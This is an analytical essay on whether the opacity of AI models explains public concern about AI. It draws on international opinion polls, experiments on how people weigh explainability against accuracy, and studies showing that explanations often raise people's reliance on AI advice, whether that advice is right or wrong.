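People who use the same models feel differently about them depending on where they live, which suggests that opacity is not the main cause of public unease. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average 54 per cent did, but the figure was 31 per cent in the United States, 32 in Japan, 76 in Indonesia and 81 in Singapore. Stanford HAI reports that people in North America and Europe were generally more nervous and less excited about AI, while excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people were nervous.

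Suppose that the level of concern in a country, *C*, is the sum of an effect of opacity and an effect of everything else about that country, such as its politics and its job market:

$$C_{\text{country}} = bO + L_{\text{country}}$$

*O* is how opaque the models are, and *b* is how much concern each unit of opacity adds. A model is no easier to explain in Singapore than in Ohio, so *O* is the same in both places. Subtracting one country from the other gives

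$$C_{\text{US}} - C_{\text{Singapore}} = L_{\text{US}} - L_{\text{Singapore}}$$

The term for opacity has dropped out, so opacity alone can't produce the difference between the countries. But the term drops out whether *b* is zero or very large, so the comparison can't show that opacity has no effect. Opacity could add ten points of concern in every country without changing how the countries rank.

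The calculation would fail if opacity affected some publics more than others. People who trust their government might hear that nobody can explain a model and assume that officials are dealing with it, while people who don't would be alarmed. Awareness of AI also differs between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, but only 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya had, so presumably fewer people there have heard that developers don't fully understand their models. In both cases, though, opacity would produce the difference only in combination with a local factor, such as trust in government or awareness of AI.

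Many local factors might explain why trust differs between countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) suggests that excitement about AI is correlated with how people see their economy. Many Singaporeans who say they trust their government to regulate AI may simply trust their government in general. A pollster could check this by also asking whether they trust it to regulate food or aircraft. Expectations about jobs matter too, but they don't determine trust by themselves. More than 60 per cent of people in Japan expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67 per cent of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs, yet the two publics had almost equally little trust in their governments on AI.

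The same reasoning applies within one country. Republicans and Democrats use the same chatbots, yet 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans told ABC and its partners that there was a high risk of AI causing human extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Between 2024 and 2025, concern in India rose by 14 points, far more than elsewhere, though the models Indians dealt with were no more opaque than anyone else's.

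International figures need careful handling because question wording matters here too. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew found that 44 per cent trusted it to regulate AI "effectively". Given that 13-point gap between two surveys of the same public, the one-point gap between Japan and the United States means nothing. The 50-point gap between the United States and Singapore is too large to blame on wording, especially as Ipsos asked the same question in both countries. Some of that gap may still arise because people in some countries agree more readily with any statement a pollster gives them.

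Concern about AI is also widespread enough that it could have a cause common to all countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that across its 25 countries more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. All these countries share the opacity of AI, but they also share the prospect of job losses, news of scams and films about rebellious machines, any of which could also contribute to the concern.

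### Whether knowing more about AI calms people

In 2025 the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people with lower AI literacy, who knew less about how AI works, tended to be more receptive to using it. The researchers attributed this to a sense of magic. A poem written by a program can seem wonderful to someone who doesn't know how the program works, and less impressive to someone who knows about training data and predicted words. A simple version of the argument for interpretability rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that people fear AI because they don't understand it and that learning more would calm them.

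If that is right, opacity makes AI more attractive to some of the people it was expected to frighten, and a good public explanation of language models might make the models less popular. But the finding is about willingness to use AI, and people who are willing to use it because they are in awe of it can also fear it. The finding also concerns what ordinary people know about a technology that specialists only partly understand. A person who learns more about AI may also learn how much the specialists don't know, so literacy and awareness of opacity could rise together.

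AI researchers are more likely than anyone else to know that neural networks are opaque, so their views are a useful comparison with the public's. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Eighty-four per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next twenty years, compared with 44 per cent of the public. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 and 23 per cent. Knowing about opacity is therefore compatible with optimism. But people who fear AI are less likely to work on it, and the experts also know much more than the public about what AI can do, which may outweigh any effect opacity has on their outlook.

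Frequent users of AI were less anxious about it than people who used it rarely or never. In Navigator Research's October poll, 40 per cent of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious and 26 per cent were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who used AI rarely or never, the figures were 11 and 58 per cent. Familiarity may have calmed the frequent users, though using a chatbot did not teach them how it computes its answers. Anxious people may also simply avoid AI. Even so, 62 per cent of frequent users favoured more regulation, as did 57 per cent of people who said they loved the technology. An effort to reassure the public might therefore succeed without greatly reducing the demand for regulation.

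### Cause, strength of feeling and behaviour

An ordinary poll could test whether opacity causes fear. ABC and its partners already put some of their October questions to random halves of their sample, about 1,270 people each, and could do the same here. One half would read that developers cannot fully explain how their models reach their answers. The other half would read an equally unwelcome fact unrelated to opacity, such as how much electricity data centres use. Everyone would then answer the same question about how worried they were.

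Each half had a margin of error of 2.8 points. The margin for the difference between them is larger by a factor of the square root of two:

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4$$

The poll could detect an effect of eight points but could not distinguish an effect of two points from noise. To test the link with dread, the pollster should also ask whether people think developers can control their models. If reading about opacity made people doubt that control and also want stricter rules, that would support Slovic's scheme much better than a ranking of worries can. Some participants will already have heard the claim in the news, so the poll would underestimate its effect. Participants would also be answering seconds after reading the sentence, and their reaction may be gone by the next day.

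Pollsters make comparisons of this kind on other subjects. Verasight found that 69 per cent of people supported making AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund, but support was five points lower, at 64 per cent, when the question linked the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders. This suggests that the source of a message about opacity could matter as much as its content. An admission of opacity might alarm people more if it came from the head of an AI company than from a campaigner.

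Polls also make it hard to tell strong feelings from weak ones, because people who care only a little can still say they are "concerned". Scales with extreme answers help a little. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, but only 17 per cent called it extremely bad. Asking people to rank issues helps more. In October, 21 per cent put AI among their top five issues, up from almost none, but 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician who reads only that two-thirds of voters want more regulation could overestimate how many of them will vote with it in mind.

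People often use AI more readily than their opinions of it would suggest. More than 60 per cent of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they interacted with AI at least several times a week, and some respondents may not have counted the AI in their maps and search results. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, most people called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, found that in most North American and European countries about half of employees regularly used AI at work, while 40 to 48 per cent trusted it. Some people evidently rely on AI at work without trusting it, perhaps because it saves them time or because their employer expects it.

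People's opinions on AI may be just as loosely connected to how they vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. A voter in that last group may strongly want strict rules but have no obvious way to vote for them.

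## Experiments on how much people value an explanation

Pollsters in autumn 2026 asked Americans about the dangers of AI and the rules they wanted for it, but seldom about explanations. Psychologists and medical researchers have asked about explanations more directly, in experiments where people rate how important an explanation is or choose between systems that do and don't give one. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven such studies, with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain.

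The researchers called an AI explainable if people could know how it reached its decisions and describe this in non-technical terms. Participants read about a series of uses of AI and rated how important it was in each that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

### Stakes and scarcity

In the first study, 170 Americans each rated twenty uses of AI from a pool of 27 drawn from newspapers, technical reports and scientific papers. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half the participants read that the AI made the decisions, and half that it only advised a person. The two groups' ratings hardly differed, which counts slightly against the idea that people want explanations because they fear losing control to a machine. But each participant read only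 one version, so none could compare the two.

In January 2021 the researchers repeated the ratings with 258 Americans and 246 Britons, chosen to match their countries' populations in age, sex and ethnic group. The average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important". In both countries, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points more than low-stakes ones. Uses that ration something scarce also scored higher, but nearly all of them had high stakes too, so the researchers couldn't separate the two influences using these ratings.

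Nussberger and colleagues therefore wrote four versions of each of five uses of AI: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring staff and giving airline seats to standby passengers. In the vaccine case, the stakes could be high or low and the vaccine scarce or plentiful. Averaged over the five uses, high stakes raised people's ratings of how important an explanation was by 0.85 points and scarcity raised them by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other. Only 84 people were included, after another 36 failed the comprehension checks. Each participant also saw all four versions, which made it obvious what the researchers were varying.

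### What people give up for an explanation

Rating doesn't force participants to choose between accuracy and explanations, so they can call both extremely important. When 261 Americans rated the importance of explanations for separate models that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, their ratings were slightly lower for the more accurate models, but the average was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy.

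In the next study, 112 people used a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They read in the instructions that more accurate AI is often less explainable in practice, which Rudin denies is a general rule. The average answer was 0.36 points from the midpoint, towards accuracy. High stakes moved it another 0.42 points in that direction, and scarcity moved it 0.30.

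In a repeat of the experiment, 1,344 Americans each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. Their average response was 0.32 points towards accuracy. The effects of stakes and scarcity shrank to 0.28 and 0.15, which the researchers called extremely small.

People therefore gave up explanations a little more readily in the cases where they had most wanted them. These responses can be consistent. A deadly flu makes a wrong decision worse and an unexplained one harder to accept. If it raises the value of accuracy more than that of an explanation, people will rate explanations as more important and still give up more of them for accuracy.

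The overall preference for accuracy was also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The published test statistic *t* and the number of answers *n* show how far the average lay from the midpoint, relative to the spread of the answers:

$$\frac{|\text{mean}|}{\text{standard deviation}} = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{19.0}{\sqrt{6720}} \approx 0.23$$

If the answers followed a bell curve, about 60 per cent would fall on the accuracy side of the scale and 40 per cent on the other. This is only a rough guide, because answers on a slider may well not follow a bell curve, but a sizeable minority probably leaned towards the end where the AI was useless. The wording may even have favoured accuracy, since the researchers defined it as making fewer mistakes.

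### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear expert witnesses and discuss a policy question before voting. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days each on a jury. They considered three systems. System A explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than human experts. System B was as accurate as the experts and could show which factors mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than the experts but explained nothing.

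| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In healthcare, nearly all jurors chose accuracy. In the other two scenarios, most gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation, and in criminal justice the least accurate system won the most votes.

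The jurors' reasons for this pattern had more to do with what a person could do with an explanation than with high stakes, which can't explain the pattern because a criminal case is serious too. One group said about the kidneys, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." A rejected job applicant, though, could use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also doubted that there was one best person for a job, and some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all. Such doubts make greater accuracy matter less, because the person doesn't believe there is a right answer for the system to find.

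The slider studies and the juries overlap less than they seem to. None of the five uses on the slider concerned criminal justice, so participants never had to make the trade-off for parole, which had the highest importance rating. Hiring appeared in both, but jurors could choose system B, an attractive compromise that was as good as a human expert. Participants using the slider could move towards an explanation only by also moving towards an AI that was always wrong.

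Discussion may also have mattered. According to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries in the 1970s, jurors heard two experts argue opposite sides and listed reasons for each before they saw any scenario. The case for accuracy is immediately obvious, but people may need longer to think of the feedback a rejected applicant could use, or the bias in a company's old hiring records. But if discussion simply made people keener on explanations, it should have done so in healthcare too.

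The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes, as van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. With only 36 jurors, one group's discussion can also change the result. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose B.

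### Doctors as black boxes

Jurors saw little need for an AI to explain a stroke diagnosis, partly because doctors don't normally explain theirs. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) argue that many people apply a stricter standard to AI than to doctors. They argue that people are reluctant to use medical AI both because algorithms seem like a black box and because people wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide.

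The first of their five laboratory-style experiments, which had 2,699 participants in all, tested that belief. People rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, then tried to write out the steps and rated themselves again. Ratings fell in both cases, but more for the doctor.

Part of the fall in participants' confidence may be a general loss of confidence rather than a discovery of how little they knew about doctors. In the experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. A general loss alone wouldn't explain why confidence in understanding the doctor fell further, unless it fell further because it started higher.

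In later experiments, some participants saw a short account of how the diagnosis works. One showed an algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles. People who saw such an account felt they understood the algorithm better and were more willing to use it. This closed the gap between algorithm and doctor in one experiment and roughly halved it in another. The researchers then ran Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. People clicked on an advertisement 6.4 per cent of the time when it mentioned checking a mole's shape, size and colour, and 3.3 per cent of the time when it did not.

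These results support the claim that explanations make people more willing to use AI, but they give little support to the claim that interpretability research is needed for this. A patient learns almost nothing about how a neural network works from a line about shape, size and colour. People would probably have clicked just as often if the network had learned to rely on something else. Cadario and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood, and a company can produce that feeling with a well-written advertisement. Real explanations can also do harm, according to a study with doctors and lay people reported in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

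Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work The Psychologist summarises, point out that judges and recruiters don't have to explain every decision either. If people distrust opaque AI partly because they overrate their understanding of human experts, making them less sure of that understanding could make AI look better by comparison, without teaching them anything more about AI.

### Newer experiments on hiring and medicine

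More recent studies have mostly replaced the slider with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Researchers can then measure how much each feature affects the choice. An option can also be both accurate and explained, so people don't have to trade one for the other.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers each make eight choices between hiring systems. A "meaningful explanation" raised the chance that they chose a system by 12.8 percentage points. Cutting the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 28.5 points. An explanation therefore affected choices about as much as this reduction in wrongful rejections would:

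$$\frac{12.8}{28.5/20} \approx 9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Having a human make the final decision mattered about as much as the whole cut from 30 to 10 per cent. A right to have a human review a rejection was worth 15.6 points, slightly more than an explanation. Wang and colleagues caution against reading such comparisons as rates at which people would trade one feature for another.

In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025), Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues showed 3,030 people in Germany descriptions of AI in a hospital. Whether the AI made more or fewer mistakes than doctors accounted for up to 10.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and transparency for up to 4 per cent. But the most transparent version was both "traceable for doctors" and constantly monitored, while the least transparent was neither, so some of that 4 per cent may reflect a wish for supervision.

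In other medical studies, people valued explanations more than accuracy. Kühne and colleagues describe a Danish conjoint study in which explainability ranked second among six features, ahead of accuracy but behind having doctors take final responsibility. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability had a weight of 26.6 per cent and accuracy 20.6 per cent. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5 to 16.0 per cent.

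Such rankings depend heavily on the levels that the researchers offer. If the hiring study had offered only error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, and if the effect is proportional, cutting the rate would have raised the chance of an option being chosen by about 7 points. The explanation, still worth 12.8 points, would then have ranked above accuracy, even though the job seekers' preferences were the same. A statement that people value one above the other therefore means little without the amount of accuracy at stake.

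In these experiments, the older finding that people value explanations even from accurate systems holds up well, but the finding that accuracy comes first holds in only some of them. Some recent studies don't show how much people value explanations because they left them out. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 Americans about accuracy, official approval, training data and the presence of a clinician, but not about explanations. An Australian experiment, *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, included accuracy and five other features, but not explainability.

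None of these experiments is about a language model, and comparable work on chatbots seems scarce. The results may not carry over to chatbots, because a hiring tool can have one error rate, while a chatbot's reliability may vary by subject, such as being good on grammar and poor on tax law. A chatbot will also give an explanation whenever a user asks, so users more often choose between explanations that may or may not be faithful than between an explanation and none.

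### When people doubt the accuracy figure

All these trade-offs require participants to accept the stated accuracy as true. Outside an experiment, the figure may come from the company that sells the system, or from tests on people unlike those it will be used on, which was the danger with the network that predicted pneumonia deaths.

Suppose an opaque tool is advertised as right in 95 cases out of 100, but a patient thinks the true figure might be only 60. A less accurate tool explains its reasoning, and because doctors can check that reasoning, the patient is confident that it is right in 85. If *q* is the probability that the advertised figure is true, the opaque tool is better on average only when

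$$95q + 60(1-q) > 85, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \tfrac{25}{35} \approx 0.71$$

A patient who is 65 per cent sure of the figure should choose the explained tool. In a trade-off study, where the researchers vouch for both figures, the same patient should choose the opaque tool, and the researchers would count her as putting accuracy first. The example favours explanations because it assumes that the explanation is faithful and that doctors can use it to spot errors.

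The hiring experiment gives some evidence against the idea that people want explanations mainly to catch mistakes, because job seekers didn't value an explanation more when wrongful rejections were more common. But they already knew the error rate. Someone told that a system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants might want to check that the true figure isn't higher, and might want this just as much if told 30 per cent. An explanation also doesn't reverse a rejection, so its value had less reason to rise with the error rate than the value of a human review, which didn't rise either.

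Explanations are only one way to check a claim. Bracic and colleagues found that people were 11 percentage points more likely to choose a medical AI if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it, even though they had also read how well it performed. The presence of a clinician raised the chance by 18 points. Perhaps people didn't entirely believe the statement about performance, or they value approval and human contact for other reasons.

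An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the stated source of the accuracy figure. Half the participants would read that it came from the seller, and half that it came from an independent laboratory. If the first group valued explanations more, part of the demand for them would come from distrust of companies. Independent testing might satisfy that part without anyone looking inside the model.

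## Experiments in which people use explained AI

Someone who says that an explanation matters may still not trust a system any more once it gives one. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies that bear on this, which they selected from 1,305 published between 2017 and 2024. On average, people trusted AI more when it was more explainable, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other:

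$$0.196^2 \approx 0.038$$

Differences in explainability therefore go with about 4 per cent of the differences in trust.

### What the average hides

The interval is narrow because it describes only the average. The individual studies disagreed far more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78 per cent of the variation between their results reflects real differences between the studies, and that the underlying correlations have a variance of 0.009. If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie in the range

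$$0.196 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.009} \approx 0.01 \text{ to } 0.38$$

Explainability may be almost unrelated to trust in one setting and substantially related to it in another, so the average relationship is of little use to the designer of a particular system.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The correlation is 0.196 in a table but 0.194 in the text, where the interval is slightly different and the test statistic is 7.68 instead of 17.13. The table's figures are consistent with one another, but a statistic of 7.68 would imply an interval of about 0.14 to 0.24, which is wider than the one in the text. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in one place, "weak" in another and "low" in a third, although the scale they cite classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. They also count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by interviews, observation and other qualitative methods, which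 is odd because the studies were chosen for their statistics. The link is probably still small and positive, but the third decimal of the correlation is unreliable.

Even an exact correlation would not show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may be more likely to call it explainable, and a careful developer may produce both clearer explanations and better advice. The studies also provide little evidence about chatbots, because Atf and Lewis focused on AI that classifies or predicts and largely left generative AI to later research. Only 25 of the 90 studies used deep neural networks, and 20 used decision trees, which people can often read for themselves.

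Explanations can work well even if the average link between explanations and trust is weak. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and her colleagues, who point out that an interpretable model can also cause distrust, because it lets people see whether they should trust it. If explanations made people trust good systems more and bad ones less, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

People's trust in a tool can depend more on who they think made it than on how it is explained. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed them their carbon footprint. Detailed accounts of the calculation made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company.

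### Recent experiments on trust

Experimenters can better test whether explanations affect trust by controlling who sees them. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had people judge loan applications with advice from two AIs, one right about 90 per cent of the time and the other about 65 per cent. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 among people who saw no explanation, 3.51 among those who saw which facts counted most, 3.87 with a fuller account and 4.22 with an interactive one they could question. But the study had only 15 participants, so at least one of the four groups had no more than three people. Sunny states that the sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but detecting one with four groups would normally take well over a hundred people. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants judged five applications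 or fifteen.

Sunny observed that participants accepted even the poor AI more readily when they could follow its reasoning or challenge it. If this holds up in a larger study, it is worrying, because a good explanation of a bad system should make people less willing to accept the system.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a larger experiment with 128 people. Each participant saw charts from seven systems for tasks such as judging credit risk and spotting faulty circuit boards. They saw every chart once alone and once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. With the text, average trust rose by 0.26 points, to 4.01 out of 5. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model had produced a similar rise. The charts were already explanations, showing, for instance, which factors counted most, so the experiment did not test how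 trust changes when people get an explanation of a system that had none.

Some of that rise may not have come from explanation. The researchers told the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where it could, and participants read in its text on circuit boards that the highlighted image had helped inspectors find 93 per cent of defects instead of 82. Most people would trust a system more after reading that. Participants who felt they understood more also reported more trust, and in the statistical analysis this feeling of understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise. But Truss and colleagues measured only the feeling, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding.

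Professionals may respond differently from online volunteers. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight people who professionally mark brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. These participants rated their trust in an AI assistant at 7.3 out of 10 when it only suggested disturbances, and at 8.8 when it also showed its confidence and the signals behind each suggestion. They rated their confidence in their own unaided work at 8.4.

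One of the eight said the AI had marked 95 per cent of events correctly. Judged by the hospital experts' markings used to train it, 62 per cent of its marks were correct. With the AI's help, this scorer marked 311 events, of which 178 were false by the same standard. Kraft and colleagues concluded that this person's trust was misplaced, but did not say the same of the group. Even in this case, the explanations may not have been the cause. The scorer had marked too many events when working alone, and relied on the AI most in a session without explanations, accepting nearly all its suggestions. It is also unclear how many of the marks were really false, because the professionals' unaided markings agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

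Explanations had a mixed effect on the quality of the work. When scorers used the AI to check work they had already done, they averaged 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a gain of 13 per cent, on a score out of 1 that penalises both missed and false events. When they had the AI's help from the start, they did slightly worse with explanations, at 0.54 against 0.58. Kraft and colleagues report a larger improvement of about 30 per cent for checking, but they compare each scorer's result with what the AI achieved alone, and the AI happened to do worse on the recordings that came with explanations. Sessions with explanations took roughly twice as long.

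### Counting overreliance

People's stated trust in an AI can differ from how much they rely on it. In research that Kraft and colleagues cite, clinicians said they were sceptical of an AI's advice but relied on it anyway. To measure reliance, experimenters need to know which advice was wrong and count how often people followed it.

Suppose a loan officer has to predict which of 100 applicants will repay and which will default. An AI gives her a prediction for each applicant, and 80 of its predictions are correct. The figures in this example are invented.

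| | Right advice (80 cases) | Wrong advice (20 cases) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 accepted, 16 rejected | 8 accepted, 12 rejected | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| With explanations | 72 accepted, 8 rejected | 14 accepted, 6 rejected | 72 + 6 = 78 |

Overreliance, the share of wrong advice she accepts, rises from 40 per cent (8 of 20 cases) to 70 per cent (14 of 20). Underreliance, the share of right advice she rejects, falls from 20 to 10 per cent. She makes two more correct decisions than before, although she now misses most of the AI's mistakes.

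Whether she gains depends on how good the AI is. If it is right with probability *p*, and she accepts a share *r* of its right advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice, her accuracy is

$$p\,r + (1-p)(1-w)$$

If the AI were right only 60 per cent of the time and she accepted its answers at the same rates, the explanations would lower her accuracy from 72 to 66 per cent. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look useful when it only makes people more likely to accept the AI's answers.

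A loan officer who accepts wrong advice from an AI might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it isn't always overreliance in the ordinary sense. Experimenters can check by asking for her answer before she sees the advice, or by giving the same cases to people who have no AI.

Much medical research can't separate the two kinds of error. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that most evaluations of explanations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the AI's advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it would have scored perfectly. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

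The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without help, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation. The prediction made the surgeons more accurate, but the further gain from the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance.

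### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in experiments that had seemed to show that explanations help, the explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. People would have done best by accepting every answer the AI gave, so the result could not show that explanations improve judgment.

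Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Their 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

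The beer reviews suggest how this happens. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI has highlighted the praise, a reader may stop before reaching the complaint. In a pilot study, people overrelied on the AI less when it highlighted both praise and complaints. Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting both only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve the final results either.

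Those highlights left out much of how the AI worked, so a defender of interpretability might expect a complete explanation to do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete explanation. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a simple formula. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, depending on the participant. Everyone who had a formula saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how much of the formula they could see.

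People who saw the two-fact formula understood it well enough to guess its predictions better than the other participants. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version, even though the formula was more accurate than the people using it. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting these errors than people who could not.

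Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd flats. In the last experiment they drew some participants' attention to the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. In another experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they met the model. That allowed the researchers to calculate how far the advice moved them:

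$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same whether people saw the two-fact formula or only the predictions of the eight-fact one. People who could see the formula corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the flat for themselves.

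This experiment is directly relevant to the hopes for interpretability research because the formula was a perfectly faithful explanation and short enough to read. But most participants had no training in statistics and little at stake, so engineers who inspect models for a living might use the same information much better.

Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models that advised them were deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were images showing which parts of a chest X-ray the model had used, which gave clinicians a chance to notice that something was wrong. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right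 73 per cent of the time. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

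### Explanations that people can check

Some researchers have concluded that people are simply prone to overreliance. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues instead that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading it. In a simple version of this idea, an AI is wrong with probability *e*, a correct answer is worth *v* to the user, and checking the AI costs effort worth *c*. Checking pays when

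$$e\,v > c$$

If the AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns a pound, a person should check the AI's answer only if they would make the effort for less than 20 pence. So it is sensible to skip a long explanation when the reward is small.

Vasconcelos tested the argument in five studies, in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much participants were paid. Explanations reduced it in some conditions. Mazes suit explanations well because following a drawn route through a large maze takes much less effort than finding one.

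The idea also helps explain the earlier failures. Readers shown highlighted words still have to read the rest of the review, and people shown a pricing formula still can't tell from it what a flat with an unusual number of bathrooms is worth. A heat map on an X-ray shows which areas influenced the model, but a doctor still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the model was right.

A route through a maze helps people check the AI's answer. It would help just as much if the AI had found the exit by a completely different method, so an explanation used for checking hardly needs to be faithful to the AI's computation. Much of what ordinary users need may therefore be evidence for the answer, such as sources or a worked solution, which a developer can offer without understanding the network. Understanding the computation is more useful to people who have to predict how a model will behave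 in untested cases.

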